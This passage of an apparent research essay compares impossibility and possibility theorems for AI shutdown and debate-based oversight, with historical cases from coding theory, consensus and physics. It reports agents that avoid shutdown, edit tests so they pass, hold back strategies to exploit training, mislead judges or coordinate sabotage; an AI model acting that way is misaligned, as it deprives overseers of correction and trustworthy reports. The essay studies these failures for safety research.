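If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice loses almost nothing from this, since asking was worth only half a point even when she never made mistakes. The danger is that Rob's beliefs are wrong. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human values correctly in advance. Neth points out that once people can send misleading signals, designers have to get the robot's prior beliefs about those values right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

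Neth also doubts the theorem's assumptions about how the robot reasons. The theorem requires a robot that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalising, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Exact conditionalising is NP-hard, so a real system would have to approximate it. An agent that thinks it might update badly can sometimes reasonably refuse free information. Neth sees a dilemma for any proof that AI agents will be safe, since strong assumptions may not fit real agents and weak ones do not imply much.

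*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops a different assumption, that the person knows everything the robot knows. In the best joint strategy, a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even though the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a coding agent has seen test results that its supervisor has not. It may expect her to stop a change she would approve of if she had seen them too. More communication never lowers the value the two can achieve together, but adding a limited amount can make the robot defer less.

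Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised, is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$ in their game. In the example with values of $+10$ and $-10$, waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. If studying her past decisions would let the robot decide with only a 5% error rate, then disabling the switch and studying them before deciding would be worth 5.5.

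### When the machine's model is wrong

An off switch is most useful when the robot has a mistaken idea of what people value, and the theorem doesn't cover this case. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or $-50$. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has mistyped a sign, which would make the robot believe the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$.

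The faulty robot is unsure about $\theta$, as the design requires. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the person tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. If designers add a shutdown command, the robot ignores it, because it values shutting down at 0. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5, more than the person can gain in any single game.

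Carey then lets the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one. Her payoff is 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, which averages 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the shutdown command. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something easier to get right than a complete model of human values, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

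*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises it meet all five of the paper's corrigibility criteria across a whole class of environments. This impossibility result does not contradict the off-switch theorem, which is about one property in one game with a rational person. The paper proposes keeping several rewards separate and ranking them, so that no amount of progress on a task can compensate for violating a safety reward.

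### Training a machine to be unsure

The off-switch theorem specifies what the robot should believe but not how to train a robot to believe it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) comes closer to practice by having the robot estimate the person's values with a machine learning model. If the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if this model represents uncertainty. The model would also have to be uncertain about the right things, unlike the robot in Carey's game, which had no doubts about the sign.

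Developers could also reward an agent directly for deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to Paul Christiano the argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance plausibly makes an agent's acceptance of correction stable. An agent trained this way might defer out of something like habit, without the uncertainty that the theorem assumes. The theorem's conclusion would then hold, but the theorem would not explain the agent's behaviour.

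Experimenters could distinguish these agents by giving a model evidence that an action is good with probability 0.6, telling it how often its supervisor makes mistakes, and letting it either ask her or go ahead. A model of the kind the theorem describes should ask when her error rate is 30% and go ahead when it is 50%, while a model that defers out of habit should ask in both cases. For many purposes the second model would be safer, because its deference wouldn't depend on how highly it rated the supervisor's judgement.

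### How a debate helps a limited judge

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to check directly, a problem called scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of software agents that, instead of fixing a program, edit its tests to always pass. An overseer who sees only the test results would reward this. In debate, a second AI system tries to point out such flaws to a judge.

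Suppose debater A states the total of about a million numbers, and debater B disputes it. A then has to state the totals of the first and second halves. If A's total is wrong, either the two subtotals don't add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one subtotal is wrong. B picks a wrong one, and A splits it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge looks up. The judge has done 20 additions and one look-up instead of about a million additions.

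Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2018. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

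The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, B can find the wrong subtotal by adding up the numbers. For harder questions, B may know that A is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number $x$ that is the product of two very large primes. A claims that $x$ is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B can run a fast test which shows that $x$ is not prime, but to find a range that contains a factor, B would have to factor $x$, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments emerged without prompting in earlier experiments on debate.

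Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol, avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. For software, though, the programmer's side would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

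Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the second debater does not have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement decides the outcome. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she got its direction right, and Bob loses the same amount.

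Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, and Bob's estimate for that range will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, he will be off by at most one percentage point.

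But Bob can also give low probabilities to the steps of a sound argument, so the protocol needs arguments that do not depend too much on any one step. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being answered wrongly, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug is stable with $\rho=4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps has $\rho=100$, as does a conclusion that depends on the parity of 100 subclaims.

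The main theorem has two halves. If honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, she can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ whatever Bob does, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. And for any Alice, there is a Bob with not too much more computing power who can hold her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

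where $\eta$ can be as small as we like if Bob does enough computing. This half does not need stability, so an unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a true claim but doesn't help Alice defend a false one.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem incorrect. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

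Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that Alice answers correctly more than $1-5\epsilon$ of the time in any approximate equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds to it, and neither can gain much by doing something else. With $\rho=4$, five levels and $\epsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy, but only if the assumptions about stability and answerable subclaims each fail on at most $0.01/4^6$ of the questions, or about one in 410,000. Each debater must also come within about 2.4 millionths of its best possible payoff, although a single final round can be worth as much as 1. Training might produce honest debaters without getting this close, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

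### What training has to achieve

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to show before such a theorem could support a claim that a real system is safe. Their system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for about 12 hours at a time in an isolated data centre, sends back a research paper, and is then reset. The developers would have to defend four claims:

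1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are mostly correct.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The theorem bears mainly on the second claim. Developers can support the first by observing that more training no longer improves the debaters, but this shows at most a local equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training does not reinforce it. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument. The theorem limits a dishonest Alice's payoff only if Bob plays well, so if he holds back, Alice can earn a high payoff from false answers.

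Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed, to see whether her reward falls. This would expose a Bob who was undertrained, but one who was deliberately holding back might continue to do so. They say they do not know how to get robust guarantees against such exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap.

The second claim also depends on human judgement. The theorem assumes that what people decide in the last round is true, so a systematic human bias would also bias the result. Alice might also use a term in different senses in different subclaims. The protocol does not penalize this, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice it. Some true claims, such as a researcher's sense that a project is promising, may have no step-by-step argument.

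The fourth claim rests on arithmetic. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 5% are bad, it takes about 50 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent coordinates all of them to sabotage the research. The session is then safe only if successful sabotage would take clearly more than 50 bad actions. They therefore restrict the argument to settings where a small number of mistakes cannot do great damage. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety this way.

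### Experiments with debate

The most relevant recent experiments train the debaters instead of only prompting them to argue. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning with an AI judge. Models trained this way often learn to please the judge with wrong answers, so their accuracy rises and then falls. With debate, the judge's performance did not decline, and the model reached a higher peak accuracy without the later fall. But in another 2026 study, which the paper discusses, the critic learned to mislead a weaker judge with spurious criticisms of mathematical reasoning, although the answering model's accuracy still rose. Both results concern accuracy on questions with known answers, and neither high accuracy nor a steady reward shows that the debaters are near equilibrium.

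There is more evidence on whether debate helps judges. Buhl and colleagues report that in early experiments it helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as the text under discussion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can also help in a harder case that matters more for training, where the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but is less capable than the model that produced the answer. The paper also cites earlier work in which debate did better than three other oversight games, although all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

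The results vary with the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. In the study's five experiments with a total of 507 people, people corrected their judgements through debate. This is encouraging for debates that people judge, but Buhl and colleagues plan to use AI models that simulate human judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people could provide. A model that responds to arguments differently from people would be a poor substitute, even if it were as accurate as they were before the debate.

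### Where each theorem may fail to transfer

The table sorts these weaknesses by the conditions for transfer.

| Condition | Off-switch game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption fit | People err and lack information; the robot's model of human values may be wrong; it may have other ways to learn | Arguments may be unstable; debaters may be unable to answer the subclaims; judges may be biased |
| Reachability | The theorem requires well-founded uncertainty but gives no way to train it | Training may stop far from equilibrium, or a debater may hold back |
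| Match between formal and intended property | Waiting when that has the highest expected value is not the same as stopping whenever told to | Giving correct answers is not the same as acting safely |

The difficulties of incomplete preferences therefore arise in other designs too. Qwen and Llama learned to choose evenly between running times without becoming Neutral, and a robot could likewise learn to be unsure about $\theta$ without becoming uncertain about its own reward function.

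Debate depends more on its theorem than the off-switch design does. Testers can see whether a robot stops when someone presses the switch, so developers could train and test for deference directly, at least in situations that are safe to stage. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so developers would have to rely on the theorem and on evidence that training has met its conditions.

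## How such theorems fared in communication, computing and physics

A possibility theorem does not imply that anyone can produce the system it describes, so we might expect impossibility theorems to be the better guide to what people can build. The theorems about shutdown and debate are too recent to test this, but we know what happened after similar theorems were proved in several older fields.

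### Shannon's limit and the codes that approach it

A noisy channel, such as a radio link, corrupts some of the bits that pass through it. Engineers add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct the errors. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved both a possibility result and an impossibility result about such codes. For a channel with bandwidth $W$, signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR}$ and the standard kind of random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

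$$C = W\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}).$$

A channel with a bandwidth of one million hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of four million bits per second. At any speed below capacity, there are codes with an error rate as low as we like, but no code is reliable above it.

Shannon proved that good codes exist without constructing one, by showing that nearly all long codes chosen at random work. A good code is therefore easy to find, unlike the parameters that compute PARITY, which a random draw would never find. The hard part is decoding. Costello and Forney (2006) explain in *Channel Coding* that the obvious decoder compares the received signal with every possible codeword, and for 1,000-bit messages there are about $10^{301}$ of them. Shannon's theorem puts no limit on the decoder's work, so it left open whether a practical code existed.

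For the first two decades, most researchers used algebra to design codes, trying to make the most similar codewords as different as possible. Their codes had many uses but did not approach the limit. By 1962 Robert Gallager had developed codes in which each of many simple checks involves only a few bits, and the decoder repeatedly revises its estimate of every bit. These codes were too complex for the hardware of the time, and the field largely forgot them for more than 30 years. Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why the neglect lasted into the 1990s, when hardware was less of an obstacle.

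In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and a colleague introduced turbo codes, which encode a message twice, the second time after scrambling its order. Two decoders then pass their estimates back and forth. At an error rate of one bit in 100,000, turbo codes came within about 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, or about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum. Sending bits without a code takes about six times the minimum power. Researchers soon rediscovered Gallager's codes and improved them. In a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, one version came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, or about 1% more power than the minimum. Another version has a theoretical threshold 0.0045 decibels from the limit.

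In 2009, Erdal Arıkan published polar codes and proved that, with fast decoding, they reach capacity on a broad class of channels. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) describes the capacity problem as more or less solved for simple links between two points, but cautions that a code that engineers can implement may still be impractical.

The possibility result was right, but 45 years passed before anyone came close to it in practice. Nobody has sent data reliably at a rate above capacity, which the impossibility result rules out. Like Arrow's theorem, the impossibility result has an approximate version, under which a system that tolerates one wrong bit in 100 can exceed capacity by at most about 9%. Engineers can send data faster by using more bandwidth or power, but this raises the capacity itself. They also use the limit to work out how much a better code could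 still gain.

### Agreement between computers that may crash

Computers that hold copies of the same data, such as a bank's servers, have to agree on every change. In the simplest version of the problem, all the working computers must settle on the same value, 0 or 1. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee this under three assumptions:

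- Messages may take any length of time to arrive, and the computers cannot use clocks to detect a crash.
- The protocol is deterministic, so it makes no random choices.
- One computer may crash without warning.

Any protocol that never lets the computers settle on different values may then run forever without a decision. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), this result settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years. Researchers already knew how to reach agreement when message delays have a known limit.

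The proof relies on the fact that the other computers can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. If a protocol always reached a decision, there would be a moment at which the outcome depended on which of two messages some computer received first. Suppose that computer falls silent at this moment. The others must decide without it, because it may have crashed. But it may only be slow, and may already have received either message first, so whichever value the others choose is wrong for one of the two orders.

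Engineers got round the theorem by dropping some of its assumptions. In 1983, Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which the computers toss coins when they cannot agree. It could still run forever, but with probability zero. If each round had a one-half chance of ending in agreement, the chance of no decision after 20 rounds would be about one in a million. Other protocols, such as Paxos and Raft, use timeouts. These protocols never let the servers settle on different values, however slow the network is, and they reach a decision once messages have arrived promptly for long enough.

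The theorem still predicts how these systems fail. Raft's servers elect a leader, and two candidates can split the vote repeatedly. Raft makes repeated ties unlikely by having each server wait a random time before it stands for election. But if messages take longer than the timeouts allow, the servers may keep holding elections and do no useful work. The theorem also lets an engineer reject any deterministic design that is said to guarantee both agreement and progress on an arbitrarily slow network, without looking for the flaw. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the theorem in 1985 that reliable agreement was impractical.

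### Bugs in systems with a proof

Paxos and Raft come with proofs that their servers never disagree. These are possibility results, and a programmer can still make mistakes when implementing the protocol. Some developers have therefore written versions with machine-checked proofs of the code itself. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched three such systems for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. The systems were IronFleet, which uses a form of Paxos; Verdi, which uses Raft; and Chapar, a data store with a weaker guarantee.

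| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected each network read to return a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that a program had passed when the prover had crashed |

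None of the bugs was a mistake in the protocols. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumes a reliable network, but the system sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One of Verdi's crashes did occur in code generated from the verified part. A function ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

The specification bugs are harder to notice because the software may still work correctly. IronFleet filtered out duplicated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug because they understood the guarantee not to cover duplicates. A user who assumed that it did would have misunderstood what had been proved.

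For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues went through a year of bug reports for four established systems without such proofs, and found 12 protocol bugs among the 555 reported. They caution against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are much larger and have far more users, and note that three verified systems and 16 bugs are small numbers to generalise from. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. All the failures were of kinds that Kang and Kim list, and none came from an inconsistency in the mathematics.

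### Training a network with three nodes

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights gets every training example right.

Their proof starts from a puzzle that no known method always solves quickly. Given a list of people and some overlapping teams, the puzzle is to decide whether the people can be divided into two groups so that no team is entirely in one group. For every such puzzle, Blum and Rivest construct a training set that the network can fit without error if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A training algorithm that was fast on every training set would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

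Blum and Rivest inferred that algorithms that see the examples one at a time are "likely to run slowly". Developers now train networks with billions of parameters this way or with small batches. Their theorem is still true, and the hardness results have become stronger. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that training a network to a given level of error is probably even harder than the problems in NP. Settling for a rough fit doesn't help in the worst case either. J. Stephen Judd had already proved that, for some networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether they can get even two-thirds of the examples right.

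These theorems are compatible with successful training because they concern the hardest training sets. A collection of photographs is very unlikely to encode a difficult puzzle about teams, so an algorithm can work well on all the data people actually give it and still take far too long on a training set built to defeat it. Researchers have learned mostly from training networks that everyday data are easier, and the hardness theorems neither imply this nor rule it out.

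The theorem also fixes the network in advance, whereas a developer can choose another. Blum and Rivest recognised this and gave an example. Suppose the output node reports whether exactly one of the two hidden nodes is on. Training this network is also NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. Exactly one hidden node is on when one weighted sum is above its threshold and the other is below, so subtracting each threshold from its sum gives two numbers whose product is negative. Multiplying out that product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single node that receives all of these, about 5,000 for 100 original inputs, can therefore fit the same data, and a standard method finds its weights quickly. The larger system is easier to train, as in the later proofs about gradient descent on very large networks.

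### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Some physicists suspected that particles also have unobserved properties, or hidden variables, that determine every result. In a book published in 1932, John von Neumann argued that no hidden-variable theory could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. According to Mermin's *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993, reissued in 2018), this claim discouraged many generations of graduate students from trying to construct one.

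But Louis de Broglie had already proposed such a theory in 1927, and David Bohm reinvented it in 1952, as *Hidden Variables* (2024) recounts. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. It gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so von Neumann's argument had to rely on an assumption that Bohm's theory violates.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, identified the flaw in von Neumann's proof against hidden variables. Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities always equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the two together. Quantum mechanics satisfies this assumption, but von Neumann also applied it to particles that share the same hidden variables, where each average is a single definite result.

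Bell used a simple model of a particle's spin to show what goes wrong. In suitable units, spin measured along any direction is always $+1$ or $-1$. The particles are prepared with their spin pointing up, and each has a hidden number $\lambda$, equally likely to lie anywhere between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The model gives the following results.

| Quantity | Result | Average over all particles |
|---|---|---|
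| Vertical spin | Always $+1$ | 1 |
| Horizontal spin | $+1$ if $\lambda>0$, otherwise $-1$ | 0 |
| Sum of the two | $+\sqrt2$ if $\lambda>-0.354$, otherwise $-\sqrt2$ | 1 |

The averages add up, since $1+0=1$, and they match quantum mechanics. The individual results don't add up, because a particle with $\lambda=0.1$ gives $+1$ for each of the two quantities but $\sqrt2$ for their sum. This isn't a contradiction, because measuring the sum requires a third experiment with the magnet at a different angle, and nobody can do all three on the same particle at once. Bell concluded that a hidden-variable theory only has to make the averages add up.

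The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann had published the same criticism in 1935. *Grete Hermann* (2008) reports that physicists almost completely ignored it for nearly 30 years. Dieks's *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) points out that the later article in which she tried to interest physicists in her work did not mention von Neumann's proof, which may be one reason they ignored her criticism.

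Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, disputes that von Neumann made a mistake. He argues that von Neumann meant the rule about averages as a definition of the sum of quantities that nobody can measure together. On this reading, von Neumann proved only that hidden variables cannot determine results in advance if physical quantities correspond to the mathematical objects of quantum mechanics in the usual way. Bohm's theory drops that correspondence. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle is at rest in a closed box, but a measurement of its momentum finds it moving, because the measurement changes the wave that guides it. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, so the rule about averages is a substantive assumption that a theory can break without changing quantum mechanics. Neither side thinks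 the theorem excludes Bohm's theory, so on either reading the students Mermin describes gave up for a bad reason.

Bell's diagnosis led him to a better theorem. He noticed that in Bohm's theory, what someone does to one particle can immediately affect another one far away, and he wondered whether every hidden-variable theory had to have this feature. In a paper he wrote after the diagnosis but published before it, in 1964, he proved that a theory without this feature cannot match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experimenters have since tested those predictions, and the results have agreed with quantum mechanics.

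### What the cases can support

We cannot use these famous cases to estimate how often either kind of theorem misleads people, because people retell a theorem's history when it is surprising. They seldom discuss impossibility results that engineers simply obeyed or constructions that nobody used.

But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all theorems. Raft and today's neural networks show that a true impossibility theorem doesn't always rule out systems good enough for practical use. Shannon's limit shows that engineers can't always find a way round such a theorem. Shannon's existence proof shows that a possibility result can be a good guide to practice even when it gives no usable system, though, as the 45-year wait shows, it may be a long time before the guidance helps anyone.

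The cases also suggest that how a theorem fares may depend on who controls its assumptions. A code's designer has to accept the channel, so Shannon's limit applies whatever the code. Other designers could use random numbers, timeouts or a larger network, and each choice broke an assumption of an impossibility theorem with only modest drawbacks. Nobody could check von Neumann's assumption by experiment, because it concerned states that nobody could prepare, and it went largely unexamined for decades. This explanation comes from a handful of cases whose outcomes we already knew, so it is only a hypothesis about other theorems.

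It is also uncertain how far these histories apply to trained systems. Engineers designed codes and protocols, and could usually explain why they worked. They could also measure a code's error rate by sending bits through it. Developers who train an agent to accept shutdown cannot measure its failure rate in situations too dangerous to stage.

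## Arguments about which kind of result deserves more weight

Developers who cannot measure a failure rate directly may have to rely on theorems, but impossibility and possibility theorems can lead them to opposite conclusions about the same agent. A developer who gives more weight to the shutdown theorems will expect a useful agent to interfere with its shutdown button, while one who gives more weight to the theory of incomplete preferences will expect that training can produce a useful agent that leaves the button alone. Both may accept every proof and still disagree about how much we can learn from the proofs about the agent that training will produce.

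### The case for impossibility results

An advocate of impossibility results could argue as follows:

1. An impossibility theorem covers every system in its class.
2. If a trained system belongs to the class, it doesn't matter which member of the class training picked.
3. It is easier to find out whether a system belongs to a class than to predict which system training will produce.
4. A possibility theorem covers only the system that its author constructs.
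5. Impossibility theorems therefore tell us more about trained systems.

A theorem covers its whole class, but the class may be narrower than anyone realises. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, gives an example from particle physics. In the 1960s, physicists wanted to combine two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries concern space and time. For example, the laws of physics stay the same if we move an experiment to another place. Internal symmetries relate different kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons, which respond equally to the strong nuclear force. Between 1964 and 1967, physicists proved a series of theorems that seemed to rule out any combination in which the two kinds of symmetry affect each other. The last of these, by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula, ended most work on the problem.

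Coleman and Mandula listed five conditions, but their list left out the fact that they represented symmetries with a mathematical structure called a Lie algebra. In the early 1970s, three groups of physicists combined the two kinds of symmetry by using a more general structure. These groups had other aims, and their first papers did not mention the theorem. Experiments have so far found no evidence that the combined symmetry, called supersymmetry, exists in nature, so the construction did not establish what the world is like either.

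Dardashti concludes that an impossibility theorem shows only that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions, without establishing which of them to give up. People who accept the same proof can therefore draw different lessons from it. Thornley responded to his own shutdown theorems by giving up the Completeness assumption, whereas Thorstad questions the premise that an agent doesn't care whether it tried to interfere with the shutdown button.

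An impossibility theorem applies to every system in its class, whichever one training produces, but training also determines whether the system is in that class. For the thousand controllers, the theorem capped the chance of success at 0.1% under one training procedure and at 95% under another. Training doesn't affect whether a system is in the class when the class depends only on the architecture, which developers choose before training starts, as in the proof that no one-layer transformer computes PARITY.

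*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) claims to prove that, beyond a certain depth of reasoning, a transformer's accuracy has a ceiling that no amount of training can raise. It also claims that anyone can calculate this depth from the network's width and number of layers. Across twelve architectures, the measured depth was between 19 and 31, and fine-tuning recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. If the proof is right, this impossibility result is practical, because a developer can find out whether it applies without knowing anything about the training.

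Most theorems about agents make assumptions about behaviour, and these can be as hard to check as the conclusion. To find out whether an agent is indifferent to manipulating its shutdown button, experimenters have to give it chances to manipulate it, and they might then simply observe whether it does. A theorem is more useful when they can check its assumptions in a safe setting and want to predict behaviour in a dangerous one. For example, they could test an agent's patience with harmless choices and use the result to predict how much it would sacrifice to avoid a real shutdown.

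A possibility theorem can cover more than one system. Shannon, for example, proved that nearly all long random codes are good. Lintilhac and Shaikh used a constructed transformer to bound the errors of trained transformers that were quite different from it.

### The case for possibility results

An advocate of possibility results could reply:

1. A single construction refutes the general claim that no system can have the property.
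2. A construction gives engineers a target.
3. Researchers can test a construction's relevance by trying to train a system of that kind.
4. Impossibility theorems offer no target and no such test.
5. Possibility theorems therefore tell us more about what training could produce.

A construction cannot refute a correctly proved impossibility theorem. It can only refute a broader claim that people have drawn from the theorem, so its value depends on whether anyone believed that claim. Bohm's theory of hidden variables refuted a claim that had discouraged generations of students. By contrast, the agent that heads straight for its own shutdown refutes the claim that no agent accepts shutdown, which few people would have made. It does not refute the more important claim that no useful agent accepts shutdown.

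The construction in a possibility proof helps engineers only if they can train a model to match it. Chiang and Cholak had an exact description of a transformer that computes PARITY but still could not train one. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate results learn the task easily, but neither resembles the construction, so an engineer who kept trying to reproduce it would have missed both.

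Impossibility theorems can also provide targets. Guo treats each of sixteen limits as a design rule, with a boundary that engineers can calculate, a penalty for crossing it and advice on what to do instead. For example, when a system finds documents in several stages before answering a question, no single score can show which stage failed, so engineers need at least as many independent measures as there are stages. Thornley's proposal also began with a search for a premise of his theorems that an agent could safely violate.

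A failed attempt to train the constructed system does not show that it cannot be trained, because a different reward or architecture might still have worked, as with the controllers that neither mathematician had examined. If training succeeds, the theorem is no longer needed to show that such a system exists. The language models that learned to choose evenly between shutdown times would prove that such models exist even if Thornley had published nothing. His theory was useful because it gave the experimenters a reason to train for this behaviour. It also predicts how such models should act when the length of a run is uncertain, which the experimenters could then test.

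Researchers can test impossibility theorems too. They can measure the assumptions on a trained system, or look for the failure that the theorem predicts.

### An illustration with probabilities

None of these objections shows that one kind of theorem is always more informative. A simple calculation helps to identify what the answer depends on. It starts from a point that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make about expert estimates of risk. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the condition that the expert's argument is sound. Suppose the expert's figure is $p$, the argument is sound with probability $s$, and the disaster has probability $u$ if the argument is unsound. The probability we want is then

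$$sp+(1-s)u.$$

We can split our expectations about a trained system in the same way. The numbers below are only illustrative and are not estimates for real systems.

Let $m$ be the chance that a system fits the assumptions of an impossibility theorem. Before anyone proves the theorem, we expect a proportion $f$ of the systems that fit to fail, and a proportion $g$ of the others. The probability of failure is $mf+(1-m)g$. The theorem implies that every system that fits will fail, so the probability becomes $m+(1-m)g$. It has risen by

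$$m(1-f).$$

For a possibility theorem, let $e$ be our prior chance that a system of the relevant kind exists, and $r$ the chance that training delivers one if it does. The probability of success by this route is $er$ before the construction and $r$ after it, a rise of

$$(1-e)\,r.$$

| Theorem | Assumed values | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | $m=0.3$, $f=0.6$ | $0.18+0.7g$ | $0.30+0.7g$ | 0.12 more likely to fail |
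| Possibility | $e=0.5$, $r=0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 more likely to succeed |
| Possibility, after experiments raise $r$ | $e=0.5$, $r=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 more likely to succeed |

With these numbers, the impossibility theorem is more informative than the construction until experiments make training look promising, though other numbers would reverse the order. An impossibility theorem changes our expectations most when the system probably meets its assumptions and we had expected the system to succeed. A construction changes them most when we had doubted that such a system could exist and training is likely to find it. A theorem that confirms what everyone already believed has little effect, however well its assumptions fit the system.

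The calculation assumes that both proofs are correct and that the formal property is the one we care about. It also holds fixed the failure rate $g$ outside the class, the chance of success by other routes, and the chance $r$ that training produces the system, though a theorem could change any of these. For example, an intricate construction might reasonably lower our estimate of $r$.

The most important simplification is that $m$, the chance that the agent fits the theorem's assumptions, stays fixed. Suppose a team has watched an agent at work and gives it a 95% chance of leaving its button alone, whether or not it fits the assumptions. With $m=0.3$, the formula raises the chance of failure from 5% to 33.5%. The team could instead use the theorem to rule out only the possibility that the agent both fits the assumptions and succeeds, and keep the relative odds of the other possibilities unchanged.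 The chance of failure then rises only to about 7%, while the chance that the agent fits the assumptions falls from 30% to about 2%.

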